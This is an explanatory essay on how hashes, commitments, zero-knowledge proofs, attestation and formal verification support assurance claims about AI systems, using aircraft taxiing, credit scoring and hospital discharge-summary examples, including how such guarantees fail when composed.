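# Shared cryptographic and verification building blocks for AI assurance

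## What has to be shown, and what kinds of evidence exist

AI assurance means giving people who did not build an AI system good reason to rely on a stated claim about it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the work as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Developers and the firms that deploy their systems do some of this work themselves, and outside firms sell it as a service. The roadmap estimates that the British market has more than 524 companies and produced about £1 billion of value added in 2024. Some assurance tools, such as flight tests and clinical trials, are specific to one industry. Others, such as digital signatures and programs that check mathematical proofs, work the same way on an aircraft as in a bank. Engineers call these general-purpose tools building blocks, or primitives.

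People who ask for assurance want different things. A hospital that buys a system wants to know whether it does what the seller promised. A regulator wants to know whether it meets a rule. An outside evaluator, whom either may hire, has to sign a finding and defend it afterwards. Investors and insurers now ask for evidence too, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by techUK, a technology trade body with some interest in saying so.

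Few of these people can look inside the system. British assurance providers say lack of access hinders their work, and the UK government reports that their clients hold back information because of commercial secrecy, haste, and fear that sharing too much will weaken security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more cannot solve this, because many of the details are secret for good reason and take an expert to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep, confidential access to a company's models, records and staff, and they define four levels of audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. With cryptography, a model's owner can also prove some facts about the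 model without showing it to anyone.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Engineers use an assurance case to set out their reasons for relying on a system. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. "Sound" is meant in the logical sense, so the premises must be true and the conclusion must follow from them.

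Suppose the claim is that a taxiing aircraft will stay on the runway, and the evidence is a log of simulator runs. The argument connecting them must show that the simulator renders the runway faithfully enough, that the runs cover the weather at this airport, and that the software in the simulator is the same as the software on the aircraft. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, and the argument keeps breaking claims into smaller ones until they rest on things that somebody has measured, proved or agreed to assume.

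According to the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, doubt about an assurance case can enter through the reasoning, the context, or the evidence. A flawless simulator log doesn't help if the airport has fog and the simulator had none. The standard covers only the structure and vocabulary of a case, not the quality of its contents, so a weak case can comply. It allows several cases for one system, since a regulator and a developer may need different arguments. It also requires cases to be kept up to date, because old assumptions may fail when the system or its use changes.

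### Three systems

The first example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the ground. Boeing built it for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (how many metres left or right of the centreline the plane is) and the heading error (how many degrees it points away from the centreline). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The neural network in a similar taxiing system, described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), has about 100 layers and a little over two million adjustable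 numbers, far fewer than a language model has.

In the credit-scoring example, which is invented but ordinary, a bank runs application forms and repayment histories through a model and lends to applicants who score above a cut-off. The bank wants to keep the model secret because competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. The applicants' data is also private. But the banking supervisor and an applicant who was refused a loan both have reason to check the scoring.

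In the hospital, a language model running on someone else's servers drafts the discharge summary that the patient takes home and the family doctor reads. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, built such a system at a London hospital trust, using GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud. They asked resident physicians whether they would sign each draft. For the nine cases held out for testing, the answers were yes for three, yes with minor changes for five, and no for one. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study by the same research centre, covering 1,294 hospital stays, that used GPT-4o-mini and left editing and sign-off to a clinician. At Stanford, 11 physicians used a workflow based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge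 summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. None of these models is current any more, so a hospital buying today will probably get a different model from the ones studied.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims about any AI system fall into five kinds. The first three are that the model is the one stated (identity), that it ran as stated (execution), and that its makers trained and tested it as stated (history). The fourth is that its outputs meet a specification on stated inputs (behaviour), where a specification is a precise statement of the behaviour somebody wants to prove. The fifth is that meeting that specification on those inputs keeps people from harm in the given setting (fitness).

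| Claim | Taxiing aircraft | Credit scoring | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The network on board is the version the engineers tested | The model in use is the one the bank's validators approved | The model, prompt and filters are those the physicians reviewed |
| Execution | Each position estimate came from running that network on the current camera image | This applicant's score came from running that model on her data | This draft came from running that model on all of this patient's notes |
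| History | The training images were the stated ones, and the test images were separate | The training data were the stated loan records, without forbidden fields | The test cases played no part in the design of the prompt |
| Behaviour | The plane stays within 1.5 m of the centreline in the stated light and weather | A higher income, all else equal, never lowers the score | Every medicine in the draft appears in the notes |
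| Fitness | Staying within 1.5 m prevents collisions and excursions at this airport | Lending by this score does not shut people out unfairly or load them with ruinous debt | A family doctor who relies on the signed summary misses nothing that harms the patient |

The system's identity includes more than the model file. The London system also had a prompt with four worked examples, a rule that dropped certain nursing notes, and a step in which GPT-4 removed repetitions from long records. The team also had to replace the default content filter, which was blocking clinical prompts as violent. A change to any of these can change the drafts even if the model stays the same. The hospital also reaches the model only over a network, and Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that such a customer cannot check which model is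 answering and may be paying for a good one while the provider runs a cheaper one.

History matters because test results are only as reliable as the separation between test and training. If the nine test cases had influenced the prompt design, a physician's signature on eight of the nine drafts would be very weak evidence. Even without such leakage the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of drafts a physician would refuse runs from 2% to 43%.

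A claim about a network's behaviour has no clear meaning unless it states the operating conditions, the range of situations in which it is supposed to hold. TaxiNet, which estimates a plane's position on the runway from images, is an example. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. Fremont and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a weaker requirement, that a plane starting up to 8 m off the centreline come within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds and then stay there. In more than 4,000 runs across varied daylight and weather, the plane met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the team reran the failures using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates, the controller succeeded every time, so the fault lay in the network. The network did badly in the dim early morning, at a crossing with another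 runway, and on clear afternoons, when the plane's own shadow moved through the picture. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to about 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the network still had trouble at the crossing.

Whether a specification fits its purpose is a separate question, even when its numbers look settled. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines TaxiNet's failure as leaving the taxiway or turning too far, and computes the probability that this ever happens. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sets the start of the error state at 8 m off the centerline or 35 degrees. A plane 5 m off the centerline breaks Boeing's rule but satisfies the 2025 paper's. A verifier can check either rule, but the choice between them depends on the pavement's width, the plane's wingspan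 and what is parked alongside.

In the hospital, even writing the specification is hard. It could require every fact in the summary to have support in the patient's record. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) applies that test to summaries written by physicians and finds identified support for only 18.8% of 33,522 facts. The other facts may still be correct, since physicians also include decisions made at discharge and things the patient told them. But it would be strange to hold a model to a rule that most of the physicians' own statements would fail. Requiring the draft to match what the physician wrote instead would reward a model for stating things it has no evidence for.

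Neither rule adequately covers what a draft leaves out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 model-written summaries, and in 24 of the 25 they agreed on at least one that mattered. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 candidates meaningful, but both did so for only 71. There is no settled definition of "complete" yet that a verifier could use. Physicians' summaries are an imperfect standard too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a blinded comparison of 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital, in which both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Whether 85.3% is enough depends on who reads the draft next and how carefully.

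### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An engineer who wrote down the hash of the tested network can hash the file on the aircraft and compare the two hashes. Because the hash depends on the exact file, saving the same network in another format also changes it.

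A Merkle tree extends this to large collections. A bank with eight loan records hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that record 3 belongs to the set, the bank hands over that record and three hashes: those of record 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. The supervisor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. For a million records, 20 hashes are enough, and the other records stay in the bank.

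A commitment works like a sealed envelope. According to Balan and colleagues, it must reveal nothing about its contents (hiding), and its owner must not be able to open it to something different later (binding). One simple method is to pick a long random number *r*, join it to the message *m*, and publish the hash of the two together, H(*r*, *m*). To open the commitment, the owner reveals both. Without the random number, if the bank published a hash of the word "approve" or "decline", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. A bank that commits to its model before an audit cannot swap it afterwards, but the commitment does not show that the model is good.

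Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Even someone who has seen many signed messages should have no feasible way to forge a signature on a new one. If a physician signs a discharge summary and somebody later changes a dose, the check fails, but it still passes if the dose was already wrong when the physician signed.

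A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, and a woman wants to convince him that their colours differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time, which cryptographers call completeness. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would be right in all *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*, about one in a million after 20. Soundness means that a false claim is unlikely to pass in this way, and the probability that it does is the soundness error. The proof also has the zero-knowledge property, because she only tells him whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew, and he never learns which one is red.

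For the bank, the statement would be that the model in this commitment, run on this applicant's data, gives this score. She can check it without seeing the model, although the score reveals a little about the model and many scores may reveal a lot. Practical systems usually remove the back-and-forth between prover and checker, so any number of people can check the same proof. Many of these systems are sound only against a cheating prover with limited computing power. Such a proof is strictly called an argument, though Balan and colleagues use "zero-knowledge proof" for both kinds. Some systems also need a trusted party to generate public data at the start. Zero-knowledge proofs still had no widely adopted standard in 2025, although signatures have long had official ones.

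Attestation relies on a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip hashes the software that the machine loads and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can replay an old answer. A hospital could compare the signed hash with that of the software it approved. If the chip maker guarded its keys and no one has broken into the chip, the hospital would learn which program was loaded, but not whether the program is any good.

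Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or a network meets a specification on every input in a stated range. Suppose the aircraft's steering code ends with two lines: if the command is above 10 degrees, make it 10; if it is below −10, make it −10. The specification is that the final command always lies between −10 and 10. Testing a thousand commands checks only those thousand, while a proof covers every number with three cases (above, below and in between). But this proof assumes that every command is a number, and the program can also encounter "not a number", a special value that computers store as the result of dividing zero by zero. This value is neither above 10 nor below −10, so both lines leave it unchanged and it reaches the steering.

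A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For the steering code, this includes the assumption about numbers, the processor, the proof checker and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, her thesis for a programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

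Claims about identity, execution, history and behaviour look much alike in an aircraft, a bank and a hospital. The specifications differ, but a hash or a verifier does the same job whatever the file is for. Claims about fitness are specific to each sector, since the width of a runway has no bearing on debt or medicines. Shared tools could spare each sector a great deal of labour if most of the work in an assurance case goes into the claims that look alike, but a better proof system would change little if the doubts that decide a case are mostly about fitness. Much also depends on whether the shared tools keep their guarantees when combined.

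## When proven parts make a proven whole

An assurance case for the bank's credit model might use a commitment to the model, a zero-knowledge proof of one applicant's score and a statement signed by a chip. Each tool usually has a proof that its guarantee holds when the tool is used alone, but the guarantees sometimes fail when the bank uses the tools together.

A property composes, under a given way of joining parts, if every system joined that way from parts with the property also has it. For example, never writing to the disk composes when programs run together, because if none of the programs writes to the disk, the combined system doesn't either. Running properly on a given machine does not compose, since two programs that each need 60% of its memory run properly alone, but one crashes when both are started. A proof that a property composes covers only one way of joining parts, so a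 proof for parts that run one after another doesn't show whether the property holds when the same parts run at the same time.

### Putting a protocol in place of its specification

The best-known composition theorem in cryptography comes from *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001). It applies to protocols, which are sets of programs, run by different parties, that exchange messages.

The theory begins with an imaginary trusted party, called the ideal functionality, that does the job perfectly. For a commitment, this party is like an incorruptible clerk. The bank gives the clerk its model, and the clerk records it and tells the supervisor only that the bank has committed to something. When the bank later asks to open the commitment, the clerk shows the supervisor the recorded model. The bank cannot change that record and the supervisor cannot see it before then, so the clerk's instructions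 serve as the specification.

In the real protocol, the bank and the supervisor exchange messages without a clerk. An adversary may control one of the two parties and read the network traffic.

The environment represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their attackers and the people who use the results. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and can exchange information with the adversary at any moment. At the end it outputs a single bit, its guess at whether it interacted with the real protocol or with the clerk.

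This would be an easy guess if the ideal world contained only the clerk, since the real one is full of protocol messages. So the ideal world also has a simulator (no relation to a flight simulator). This is an attacker who knows only what the clerk lets an attacker know, and who has to make up messages that look like the real ones. A protocol realises the functionality if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that no environment with feasible computing power can tell the two worlds apart. In symbols, the difference

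|Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal world]|

must be negligible. If a simulator can fake everything the adversary sees, the adversary gained nothing from the real messages that it couldn't have got from the clerk, who gives nothing away.

Suppose engineers design a larger system with clerks in it and prove that it meets its specification. By the composition theorem, they can replace each clerk with a protocol that realises it, and no environment will detect the change. The idea of the proof is that if replacing one clerk made a detectable difference, the rest of the system would be an environment that can distinguish the protocol from the clerk, which the definition rules out. The engineers can therefore replace the clerks one at a time. If each replacement shifts the environment's guess by at most ε, then *m* replacements shift it by at most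 *m*ε.

Earlier definitions let the environment act only before and after the protocol ran. Canetti notes that some natural protocols satisfy such a definition but become insecure when two copies run at once and are attacked together. In his definition, the environment exchanges messages with the adversary throughout the run. The simulator also cannot rewind the environment, meaning return it to an earlier point and try again. Rewinding had been the standard technique in older proofs.

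The person who assembles the bank's system can then treat the commitment as a locked drawer and leave its hash functions to the people who built it. But the theorem preserves only what the clerk's instructions cover. If they don't mention how long each step takes, the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker learning something from the timing. The basic theorem also assumes that copies of a protocol share nothing. Real sessions often share a signing key or a hash function, and these cases require extended versions of the theorem.

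### What a composable commitment costs

Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no protocol between just two parties can make sealed-envelope commitments universally composable without some prior setup, even though these commitments are among the oldest tools in the field.

The simulator must handle two cases without rewinding anything. When a dishonest bank sends a commitment, the simulator must work out from the messages which model is inside and tell the clerk. When the bank is honest, the simulator must produce a fake commitment before it knows the model and later open it to whatever the model turns out to be. But if a simulator could read a model out of the messages alone, a nosy supervisor who receives the same messages could run the same program, and the commitment would not hide the model.

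The simulator needs an advantage that no real party has. Canetti and Fischlin provide this advantage through a common reference string, which is public data that an honest source draws at random and everyone uses. In the security proof, the simulator generates the string itself and keeps a trapdoor, a secret that lets it read commitments and open fake ones. In real use, nobody should have the trapdoor. If the bank generated the string, it could open its commitment to a different model after the audit, and if the supervisor generated it, the supervisor could read the model. The string's origin therefore belongs in the trusted base. Helper servers can replace the string if most of them stay honest.

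Both of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols commit to one bit at a time. A network with two million adjustable numbers, each 32 bits long, would need 64 million commitments, though cryptographers have since found much more efficient schemes. A common reference string also allows composable protocols for tasks well beyond commitments. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) used one in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* to let parties compute jointly on private data. In *New Notions of Security*, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) instead changed the security definition to avoid trusted setup.

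The simple commitment H(*r*, *m*) is the hash of a random number and a message. Cryptographers can prove that it composes if they treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary public box that returns a fresh random output for each new input and the same output for a repeated input. The box is the setup in this proof, whereas an actual hash function is a short program that anyone can read and run.

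### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers ask the same question about components that nobody is attacking. They give each component a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee in return. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨B⟩ for "whenever A holds, component M ensures B". The assume-guarantee rule is then:

from ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, conclude ⟨A⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨C⟩.

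In the aircraft's steering code, for example, the last two lines keep the command between −10 and 10 degrees, provided the command is a number. Suppose the engineers also prove that the controller feeding those lines always produces a number, provided both of its position estimates are numbers within a stated range. The rule combines the two proofs to show that if the estimates are numbers in that range, the controller never passes "not a number" to the last two lines, and the final command lies between −10 and 10 degrees.

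The assumption about the command is no longer needed, but one about the estimates remains. Someone has to show that it holds for the camera and the neural network, and useful contracts are much harder to write for networks. This kind of theorem is weaker than Canetti's. A universally composable protocol is safe in any environment with feasible computing power, while a component with a contract is safe only where its assumption holds, which someone has to check wherever components connect.

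The rule becomes dangerous in a loop, where each part relies on the other's guarantee. Suppose a steering program keeps the nose wheel within 10 degrees as long as the speed stays below 20 knots, and a governor keeps the speed below 20 knots as long as the wheel stays within 10 degrees. These contracts, if read as simple if-then statements, don't guarantee that either limit holds, because both statements are true when both limits are broken. An aircraft doing 30 knots with the wheel turned fully to one side would violate neither contract.

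In the early 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out the conditions under which circular reasoning of this kind is sound. In their version, a component must meet its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings meet the assumption. The wheel is within its limit at step *n* + 1 if the speed was within its limit up to step *n*, and the governor's contract has the same form. Both must also start within their limits, whatever the other does. By induction, both limits then hold at every step, because if both held up to step *n*, both hold at step *n* + 1.

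The argument only works for safety properties, those of the form "nothing bad ever happens", because a violation of one has a first moment. A violation of a liveness property, "something good eventually happens", has no first moment. Suppose the hospital's drafting service will send a summary once the pharmacy system has confirmed the medicines, and the pharmacy system will confirm them once it has the summary. Each contract has the form "I will eventually send if you eventually send", so both systems can meet their contracts by waiting forever. Abadi and Lamport's theorem excludes this case because it lets an engineer derive each component's assumption only from the safety parts of the other components' guarantees. To prove that the summary arrives, somebody has to show that one of the two systems sends without waiting for the other.

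### Guarantees that disappear in the join

Cryptographers learned early from zero-knowledge proofs that secure protocols can become insecure when combined. *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) constructs two protocols that each reveal nothing when run alone but leak information when run side by side.

In the first protocol, the prover asks a random question that is too hard for the checker and reveals a secret if the checker answers correctly. The secret is safe because no checker can answer. In the second protocol, the checker asks such a question and the prover answers it. The answer looks like a random string, which the checker could have made up, so the checker learns nothing from it. A dishonest checker who runs both protocols at once can get the secret by asking the prover's question from the first protocol in the second, then giving the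 prover's answer back in the first.

Goldreich and Krawczyk also proved that the original definition of zero knowledge fails even when proofs run one after the other. By then, cryptographers had proposed a stronger definition that allows for whatever the checker already knew, and sequential runs are safe under it. Neither definition makes parallel runs safe. Running 20 rounds of challenges at once would save time and keep the chance of successful cheating just as low. But Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that the standard method cannot prove that parallel versions of the classic proofs are zero-knowledge, unless the underlying problems were easy to begin with.

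Daryl McCullough found a similar surprise in computer security in 1988, when he studied systems with secret and ordinary users. Such a system is secure, roughly, if nothing ordinary users see depends on what secret users do. A simplified version of his example has two machines. Each sends a random number of secret messages of its own, counts all the secret messages going in and out, and shows ordinary users whether the total is odd or even. On its own, each machine displays "odd" or "even" with equal probability, whatever the secret users do.

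Suppose the two machines are now connected so that each machine's own messages go to the other. Secret users send *s* messages to the first machine, which sends *r* messages to the second and receives *t* back. The first machine counts *s* + *r* + *t* and the second counts *r* + *t*. The random numbers that hid the count are now the same in both totals, so they cancel, and an ordinary user who compares the two displays learns whether *s* is odd. McCullough later defined a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when machines are connected.

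Commitments can fail in a related way. Canetti and Fischlin point out that it is easy to construct two commitment schemes that are each safe against copying within the scheme, but that let someone who receives a commitment in one produce a commitment to a related value in the other. In a sealed-bid auction, that person could bid a pound more than a rival without knowing the rival's bid, then open the commitment after the rival had opened hers.

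Proofs have the same weakness, called malleability, if someone who has seen a valid proof can turn it into a valid proof of something else. Abdolmaleki, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) list protection against this, or non-malleability, as a requirement for short zero-knowledge proofs in large systems, along with composability and less trust in whoever generates the reference string. Faonio and Russo (2026) proved in *Sumcheck-based zkSNARKs are Non-Malleable* that one widely studied family has this protection. A buyer has to ask for non-malleability by name because the basic definition of soundness does not include it.

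### A sound proof, a good hash function and a false statement

The most worrying case for AI assurance involves the step that turns an interactive proof into a file that anyone can check. In many interactive proofs, the checker sends only random numbers, called challenges. The prover has to fix each message before it learns the next challenge, which stops it from cheating. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, replaces the checker with a hash function. The prover hashes everything so far and uses the result as the next challenge, and anyone can recompute the hashes afterwards.

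Builders can get this wrong by hashing too little. If the hash leaves out part of the public statement, a dishonest prover can see the challenge first and then choose that part to suit it. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a system for proving what a hosted model computed when it scored another model's answers. To guard against this attack, the system hashes the request's identifier, the commitment to the model's weights, the checker's identity, the configuration and every earlier message before it derives a challenge. A prover then cannot reuse a challenge for another request or setup.

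Cryptographers can prove the transformation sound if the hash function is a random oracle, but even a careful builder has to assume that a real hash function is good enough. For decades, the known counterexamples were protocols designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found one in a standard protocol that companies use. That protocol is based on GKR (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum), a method for proving that a computation was done correctly.

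A general-purpose proof system can prove statements about any program, including one that calculates the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues constructed a program that computes, as it runs, the challenge that will be used in the proof about it. This would be impossible with a live checker, who wouldn't have drawn the challenge yet. A hash function makes the challenge predictable, so attackers can arrange the program's output to make a false claim pass at exactly that challenge. They can do this for any hash function. The interactive proof is sound and the hash function need not be flawed, so the fault lies in how they are combined.

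In a stronger result, Khovratovich and colleagues proved that for any program and any false output an attacker chooses, there is another program that computes the same function but lets the attacker produce an accepted proof of that output. Testing the program's behaviour therefore won't reveal the problem. If the bank, which has a reason to cheat, writes the program that the proof system runs, it has the control the attack requires. The supervisor would do better to insist on a fixed public program that takes the weights as data. Even this may not be enough if the fixed program is so general that it can run other programs hidden in its data, because the researchers also sketch attacks on that arrangement.

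Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the paper exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), is more critical of relying on idealised models. He thinks they sometimes make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure.

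Later work makes the contrived cases seem less remote. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems that automatically convert a program into the equations they prove, as many modern ones do. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable when the conversion is expressive enough and the attacker controls the program. Neither paper reports a theft or a forged proof in real use, and Schneier may still be right about that. But an assurance case has to hold against a prover who deliberately looks for contrived programs.

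Fenzi also proposes a repair in which the builder derives the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program that generated them. Fenzi proves that the soundness of the whole then reduces to that of the same protocol for ordinary equations. This closes the new gap, but the whole still relies on the old assumption about hash functions.

The repairs for GKR are less settled. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest admitting only programs too simple to compute the hash function, or making the prover commit to some intermediate values, but they leave open whether either is secure. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider the restriction on programs impractical, because designers make hash functions small and fast, while people use proof systems to check large computations. They propose that the prover solve a puzzle before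 each challenge and hash the solution along with everything else. To predict its own challenge, a program would have to solve the puzzle too, and they make the puzzle require more computation than the program can do. The checker only has to verify the solution, which is quick. They prove this secure for three-message protocols in a model where the program may consult the random oracle, but an attack that exploits the inner workings of a real hash function could still succeed.

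Computer-checked proofs do not remove the difficulty by themselves. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers a GKR-based way of proving changes to a Merkle tree, and a proof checker has verified the core of the argument. However, the theorem is about the interactive protocol and explicitly excludes the Fiat–Shamir step that the running software uses. A buyer who reads "machine-checked soundness" has to ask whether the proof covers the interactive protocol or the version the software runs.

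### Proofs that share a commitment

Proofs about different stages of a model's life usually come from different proof systems, at different times and perhaps from different firms. They can be combined safely if they are about the same hidden data. Benarroch, Campanelli and Fiore describe a kind of proof designed for this purpose, used for proving statements about values inside commitments, in *Community Standards Proposal for Commit-and-Prove Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. Campanelli, Fiore and Anaïs Querol built LegoSNARK in 2019 as a toolkit that uses a specialised proof system for each part of a large statement and links the parts through commitments.

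Suppose *c* is a commitment to a model's weights *w*. One proof shows that the prover knows weights inside *c* with property 1, and another shows that the prover knows weights inside *c* with property 2. Binding prevents the prover from opening *c* in two ways, so the same weights must have both properties. If the proofs have soundness errors ε₁ and ε₂ and a cheating prover can break the binding with probability at most ε₃, this conclusion is wrong with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. The argument needs proofs of knowledge, which show that the prover has the weights. Proving only that suitable weights exist is not enough, because in many commitment schemes every string has a valid opening to some suitable *w*, even if the prover doesn't know it.

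The bank's supervisor might receive these two proofs:

- Training: the weights in commitment C₁ are the result of running the stated training program on the loan records with Merkle root D.
- Inference: the weights in commitment C₂, run on this applicant's data, give a score of 612.

If C₁ and C₂ are the same string, the applicant's score came from a model trained as stated. If they differ, the bank may have trained a fair model for the first proof and scored her with another that uses her postcode as a stand-in for her ethnicity. Both proofs would still pass because both statements are true, but together they would show nothing about how the model that scored her was trained.

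Different strings don't prove that the models differ, either. Each commitment contains a fresh random number, so an honest bank that commits to the same weights twice gets two unrelated strings. The bank can link the commitments with a third proof, which shows that C₁ and C₂ contain the same weights. But proof systems work with whole numbers, so the inference proof usually covers an integer version of the model. The third proof is then more complicated, because it has to show that a stated rounding rule turns the weights in C₁ into those in C₂.

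The remaining joins need the same care. The inference proof should refer to a commitment to this applicant's data, or the bank could present a proof about somebody else. The root D has to be the one the supervisor checked against the bank's books. A proof of computation cannot verify data that enter the system from outside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes proving that a program ran on its input from proving that the input came from a particular source. Neither establishes that the source was correct, so every proof can be valid even if a credit bureau's entry about the applicant is wrong.

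A claim joined through shared commitments depends on everything each proof system needs, including any reference string, and on the comparison of the commitments, so sharing commitments does not shrink the trusted base. The comparison is one line of code, and someone has to make sure the checking software contains it.

### Adding up the errors

Every proof has some chance of letting a false statement through, and the chances add up. If *N* proofs each have a soundness error of at most ε, the probability that at least one false statement passes is at most *N*ε. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds even if the errors depend on one another. With an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per proof and 2²⁰ proofs, the bound is

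2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰,

or about one in a million.

A large provider that writes a thousand discharge summaries a day, each a thousand words long, would need about 2²⁰ proofs a day to prove every word separately, if it could afford to produce them. With an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per proof, the bound on the total error after a year is 365 × 2⁻²⁰, or roughly one in 2,900. This bound is pessimistic in one respect, because a provider who cheats on every word will fail nearly every check, and the hospital will notice long before a false proof passes. A designer who doesn't want to rely on the hospital noticing can choose a total error first and calculate the per-proof error from it. A total error of 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2²⁰ proofs requires an error of 2⁻⁶⁰ per proof.

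The error figure for each proof has to describe the proof people actually check. A cheating prover gets one try against a live checker, but after Fiat–Shamir it can try out first messages in private, hashing each one until it gets a convenient challenge, and publish only the attempt that works. In the theorem of Arnon and Yogev, the error therefore grows in proportion to the number of hashes the attacker can compute. An interactive error of 2⁻⁴⁰ would then be far too large, since a modern graphics card can compute 2⁴⁰ hashes in minutes. A statement such as "soundness error 2⁻⁴⁰" means little unless it specifies whether it refers to the interactive proof or to the finished file, and how much computing the attacker is assumed to have.

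Privacy losses add up in much the same way. Differential privacy is the usual measure of how much a published result reveals about any one person. A procedure has privacy loss ε (a different quantity from the soundness error) if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Publish two results from the same records, with losses ε₁ and ε₂, and the factors multiply:

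e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Suppose the bank publishes a fairness statistic about its loan records with a loss of 0.1. One person's record can then change the probability of any result by about 10%. After 50 such statistics, the total loss is 5 and the factor is up to 148, which protects hardly anyone. More refined theorems give lower totals for many small losses. Adding up 5,000 results with a loss of 0.01 each gives 50, but a theorem that Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010 lowers this to about 4.2, with a one-in-a-million allowance for failure.

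A designer can usually reduce the soundness error with a modest amount of extra computing. Reducing privacy loss is harder, because halving the loss from a published statistic typically means doubling the random noise in it, which makes it less useful to the supervisor. The total loss also counts everything anyone publishes from the same records. If the bank's validators and an outside auditor each stay within a loss of 1 without knowing about the other, the applicants' total loss can reach 2, so somebody has to track the total for the whole dataset.

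## Proving which model produced an output

The hospital wants to know that each draft summary came from the model its physicians reviewed, and that the model processed all of the patient's notes. A proof of inference can cover both. The provider publishes one commitment to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, give this output.

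Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one such system in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The statement to prove is

y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the prompt, y for the output and r for a seed that settles the model's random choices. Prompt and output are both lists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces its output one token at a time. F has to be an exact mathematical function, and the checker needs a way to test it that takes far less work than running the model.

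### From a neural network to equations

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only the leading digits of each number, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A graphics card may add in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which can change one token and then every token after it. The same model and prompt can therefore produce different outputs, so "the output of this model on this prompt" is too vague to prove.

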